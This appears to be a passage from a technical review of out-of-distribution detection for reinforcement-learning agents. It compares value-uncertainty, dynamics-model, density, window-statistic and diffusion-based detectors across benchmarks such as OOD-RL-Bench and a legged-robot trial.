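Here $Q^*$ is the true value in the new environment, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the ensemble's estimates. If every member values a movement at 10 but its true value on a waxed floor is 2, the variance is 0 and the squared error is 64. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low variance is not enough to show that an environment is familiar, since the members may agree by coincidence.

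They also tried the method on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. They first recorded ten runs with a safe default policy and computed the ensemble's variance on those data. For a policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body, the variance exceeded the threshold, so they didn't deploy it. After further training with a range of 3 kg, the variance fell below an updated threshold. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and polished stone for 60 seconds at a time, carried a 3 kg load and completed every trial.

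The approved policy worked in the trial, but the rejected one never ran on the robot, so the trial doesn't show that the alarm was correct. Further training also changed both the variance and the threshold, so a policy could pass partly because the threshold had risen. In simulation, Danesh and colleagues did run policies without the check and found that returns rose as variance fell over three phases of training. But more training on a wider range of environments should improve both, so this relation doesn't establish that variance can identify the bad policies within one phase.

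The method needs data from the place where the robot will work, so it is a check before deployment. Danesh and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample can produce overconfident policies. A detector that monitors a running robot has to judge each new situation without that data.

The tests of UVU and DEVOTE examined value uncertainty more closely, but neither used matched-time evaluation under faults that begin during an episode. Mittag and colleagues ran such an evaluation in six environments, with ten independently trained policies in each, but none of their fifteen detectors uses the agent's value function. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how value uncertainty would rank once ordinary drift within an episode no longer counts as detection.

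## Detectors that do not use the value function

A recorded transition contains the next state the agent observed. That state never changes, so a network trained to predict it has a fixed target, unlike a value network. If moving targets are the main obstacle to detection, detectors based on next states and other recorded quantities should do better than detectors based on value uncertainty.

The mix of data can still change, which is ordinary covariate shift. When an agent switches corridors, it collects fewer transitions from the old one, and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, may become less accurate there. Most of the tests below don't have this shift, because the researchers fit their detectors to data from an agent that has finished learning.

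### What each detector measures

| Score | Trained on | High when | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a dynamics model | Transitions | The next state differs from the prediction | Rare states with predictable outcomes, changed rewards |
| State density | States | Few recorded states lie nearby | Changed dynamics, as long as the states look normal |
| Statistics over a time window | Short sequences of states | The level or shape of a signal changes | Changes that leave those statistics the same |
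| Reconstruction error | States, actions or transitions | The model can't restore its input | Unfamiliar inputs that the model restores well |
| Policy entropy | The agent's own training | The policy has no clear favorite action | Unfamiliar states where the policy favors one action anyway |

PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, is a leading detector of the first kind. Each network $m$ in its ensemble predicts a distribution over next states. The detector draws several samples from each distribution and measures the squared distance from the observed next state to the closest sample:

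$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\big\|s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\|^2$$

Taking the closest sample makes the score tolerant of randomness. If a hallway leads to room A or room B at random and the model has learned both outcomes, some sample will probably lie near the room the agent enters. But if the hallway starts leading to A every time, each transition still gets a normal score.

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) detects changed dynamics from the prediction errors of a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) notes that earlier work on such detectors covered only noise-free environments with deterministic transitions, where any prediction error is suspicious.

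Policy entropy is the entropy of a policy's action probabilities. With two actions, it is 0.06 if the policy picks one of them 99% of the time and 0.69 if it picks each half the time. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, expected training to lower the entropy in familiar states. They trained each PPO agent on four levels of CoinRun, a video game that can generate new levels, and took the unfamiliar states from other levels. Eight of the 40 agents learned the game well enough to be tested.

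Their entropy did fall, but detection got worse. The median AUROC dropped from 0.74 after the first policy update to 0.63 for the final policy. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, scored 0.65. The researchers suggest that the policy network begins with general features and later concentrates on those that help it play. Policy entropy is the only score in the table without a fixed target, because PPO trains its policy on value estimates that keep changing. The drop in its AUROC therefore isn't evidence against detectors with fixed targets.

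### Eight detectors and nine anomalies

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on LunarLander, using one trained deep Q-network to control the lander. The researchers fitted every detector to the same 30 normal episodes and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies. Each anomaly begins a third of the way through an episode of up to 500 steps.

For five anomalies, they altered the recorded observations after a normal flight, so the agent never reacted to the change. For the other four, they changed the simulation during the flight, because a faulty engine leads the agent into states that an edited recording wouldn't contain. The table shows the best detector for each anomaly by matched-time AUROC. The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raises an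 alarm at its own threshold, and 334 means it never raised one.

| Anomaly | Test | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings dropped to zero | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Recorded | State density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
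| Delayed readings | Recorded | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine control | Live | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger movements after one action | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Gradually larger movements | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal state that arrives up to ten steps late. A density detector can't identify them, and even PEDM, which compares consecutive states, detects them poorly. The density detector does best on the stuck control because the fault soon pushes the lander into unusual states. It responds to these consequences of the fault, as a value network also could.

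PEDM has the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Its alarm threshold is the highest score on held-out normal data, so it reacts slowly even when anomalous scores are clearly higher than normal ones. Window statistics average an AUROC of 0.839 with a delay of 49 steps. When all movements become larger, window statistics reach an AUROC of 0.899 and raise the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. PEDM also detects large changes better than small ones, with an AUROC of 0.927 when each movement is 2.2 times its normal size and 0.608 when it is 15% larger.

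The remaining averages are 0.730 for density, 0.720 for disagreement among dynamics models, 0.705 for the autoencoder and 0.649 for distance from the average state. Two other detectors were near chance. One measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate (0.539), and the other adds up small deviations over time (0.495).

The disagreement score is the most relevant to moving targets. It comes from an ensemble that learns to predict next states, so its targets are fixed, but it still scores 0.15 lower than PEDM. The two ensembles differ in design and in the information they use. Disagreement depends only on the current state and action, while PEDM compares its predictions with the next state that actually occurred. On a newly waxed floor, models that all predict the usual movement will agree and all be wrong, as can also happen with an ensemble of value functions.

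A detector's score can drift even when its target is fixed. Mittag and colleagues describe drift within normal episodes, which also occurs in the errors of learned models, particularly near the end of an episode or when the agent makes contact with something.

*OOD-RL-Bench* includes no value-based detector, even though its agent is a value network. It therefore can't show whether detectors with fixed targets outperform those with moving ones. It also tests only one policy in one environment, so its ranking of detectors may not hold for robots or camera images.

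### Two statistics instead of 794

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, which computes 794 statistics over a short window of each sensor's readings. It scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest after few splits.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced the 794 statistics to two. One is the mean of the window, and the other measures how similar the last reading $x_w$ is to the $w-1$ readings before it:

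$$k = s\,\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\Big)$$

With their settings of $s = 1.5$ and $w = 10$, a constant signal has a similarity of 1.5. If $\sigma^2 = 9$ and the last reading differs from each of the other nine by 1, it drops to 0.55. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

For noise that is correlated over time, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests. The paper's text gives it all 24, but its own results show PEDM ahead once, by 0.87 to 0.82, under strong noise on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Changed dynamics on the same arm gave a different picture:

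| Change on Reacher | PEDM, minor | DEEDEE, minor | PEDM, severe | DEEDEE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions scaled | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Noise in actions | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Actions offset | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Body mass | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| External force | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

PEDM's AUROC usually rises sharply with the size of the change, while DEEDEE's never does. Aljaafari and colleagues compared detector scores from before and after the anomaly began in the same episode, so ordinary drift may account for part of these AUROCs. DEEDEE's results on Pusher, another robot arm, also fit that explanation, because its AUROC was 0.84 or 0.85 in eight of ten tests, whether the change was minor or severe. A matched-time test would settle whether drift contributes.

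### A comparison that includes value uncertainty

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses and reconstructs the observed next state, given the state before it. The reconstruction error should be larger for rare transitions than for frequent ones. The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors exceed a threshold taken from a calibration set of normal transitions.

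The paper guarantees that the detector catches a share $1-\delta$ of OOD transitions, provided that the calibration set is large and representative. But that set contains no OOD transitions, so the guarantee also requires errors on OOD transitions to be at least as large as normal errors. The method also sets the threshold very low. With $\delta = 0.05$, only the smallest 5% of calibration errors lie below it, so a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of normal transitions. Requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold reduces this to about 77% if the errors are independent, but it also lowers the guaranteed detection rate to about 77%, because errors on OOD transitions may be no larger than normal. The paper acknowledges the high false-alarm rate and leaves it to future work.

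The experiments are more informative, because they test a value-based detector in the same environments. This is UBOOD with dropout. One test contrasts frequently visited states with rare ones in the original environment, and another changes physical quantities such as gravity. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Environment | Rare states, autoencoders | Rare states, UBOOD | Changed physics, autoencoders | Changed physics, PEDM | Changed physics, UBOOD |
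|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.669 |

Value uncertainty detects rare states almost as well as the autoencoders do, and better on Pendulum, but it is worse than they are at detecting changed physics in every environment tested. If moving targets were the main problem, value uncertainty should do badly in both tests. The results fit the simpler explanation that a value network receives no information about what happened after the action.

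The evidence is limited, though. The rare states also had highly random transitions, so a detector could score well by responding to randomness. The paper omits UBOOD's results for randomly perturbed actions on the grounds that the method is unsuited to them. It also tested only the dropout version of UBOOD, although ensembles had done better in UBOOD's original experiments.

### Detecting unusual actions with diffusion

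*Beyond Penalization* addresses offline learning, where the detector must recognize actions that the dataset doesn't support. Its method, DOSER, trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. DOSER scores an action by adding random noise to it, using the network to restore it in one step given the current state, and measuring the distance between the original and restored actions. A second diffusion model scores states the same way.

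To test the action model, the researchers took 5,000 recorded state-action pairs and made an OOD copy of each by adding noise to the action. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal errors, which produced 43 false alarms, or 0.9%.

| Noise added to the action | AUROC | OOD actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 97% |
| 5.0 | 1.000 | 100% |

The detector missed 42% of the least noisy actions despite an AUROC of 0.964. Its score would also miss the waxed floor, because it depends on whether an action is usual in a state, not on what the action does.

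In the paper's small example, where an agent moves along a line, DOSER separated recorded from unrecorded actions, while an ensemble of dynamics models and a dropout network did not. The labels were fixed, so moving targets can't explain those failures. The dynamics models' low uncertainty may even have been justified. If each action is a step along the line, a network can learn that the position changes by the size of the step and correctly predict the results of steps that weren't in its training data.

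### Novelty or relevance

A detector may miss novelty if it predicts correctly in new situations. The main argument for value uncertainty, however, is that a detector that flags all novelty may stop an agent that is doing well. A repainted wall lowers the density that a model assigns to a camera image, and a flickering lamp can raise the error of a dynamics model, though neither changes the return. Because a value network is trained to predict the return, training encourages it to be insensitive to both.

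Dynamics errors also weight all parts of the state equally. Suppose a lander high above the ground is 0.5 units to the side of its predicted position, and another just above the ground is falling 0.1 units faster than predicted. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so the first lander's score is 25 times as high, although the second may be about to crash.

*OOD-RL-Bench* counts every step after the onset as anomalous, whatever happens to the lander, so it doesn't measure relevance. In the recorded tests, the researchers altered the observations after the flight, so the return can't change. The four highest AUROCs in the benchmark come from these tests.

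Value uncertainty measures how poorly the data determine a value, not how far the return will fall, so it doesn't measure relevance directly either. It can be high for an unfamiliar route that turns out to be safe. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* discusses a case like the corridor with the unopened door, where the current transition is familiar but its value is uncertain. The paper classifies the transition as in-distribution, although it may lead to an OOD transition later.

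DOSER combines the two approaches. It first uses reconstruction error to find unusual actions. A dynamics model then predicts the state each action leads to, and DOSER treats the action as beneficial if that state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state reached by the best familiar action. Penalizing all unusual actions gave an average score of 91.6 on nine robot datasets, while penalizing only the harmful ones and rewarding the beneficial ones gave 93.2. The gain is small and depends on the dynamics model. With a poorly trained model, DOSER did worse on one dataset than the uniform penalty did.

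*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to measure relevance. It scores performance on a fixed scale for each task and records the change from the last observation before a shift to the first one after it, before the agent has learned from the new situation. If an agent's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the immediate impact is −0.3. A benchmark could use this measure to count alarms separately for harmful and harmless shifts.

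A value-based detector could also use the observed outcome by monitoring the temporal-difference error. This error would respond to a slippery floor if slipping led to a state of lower value, but not to a flickering lamp if the flicker left the network's value estimates unchanged. Random outcomes would also raise the error, so the detector would need to correct for normal variation. *OOD-RL-Bench* records the rewards and next states that such a detector needs.

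None of these studies compares fixed and moving targets with the same data, network and anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* keeps the data and anomalies the same but has no value-based detector, and Aljaafari and colleagues describe UBOOD without testing it. The comparison that includes UBOOD compares a dropout network with five autoencoders, so both the networks and the targets differ. A cleaner experiment would train three identical ensembles on episodes from one frozen policy. One would predict next states, one bootstrapped values and one Monte Carlo returns, and each would score anomalies by the disagreement among its members. The difference between the two value ensembles would show the effect of moving targets, though some of it could come from the extra noise in full returns.
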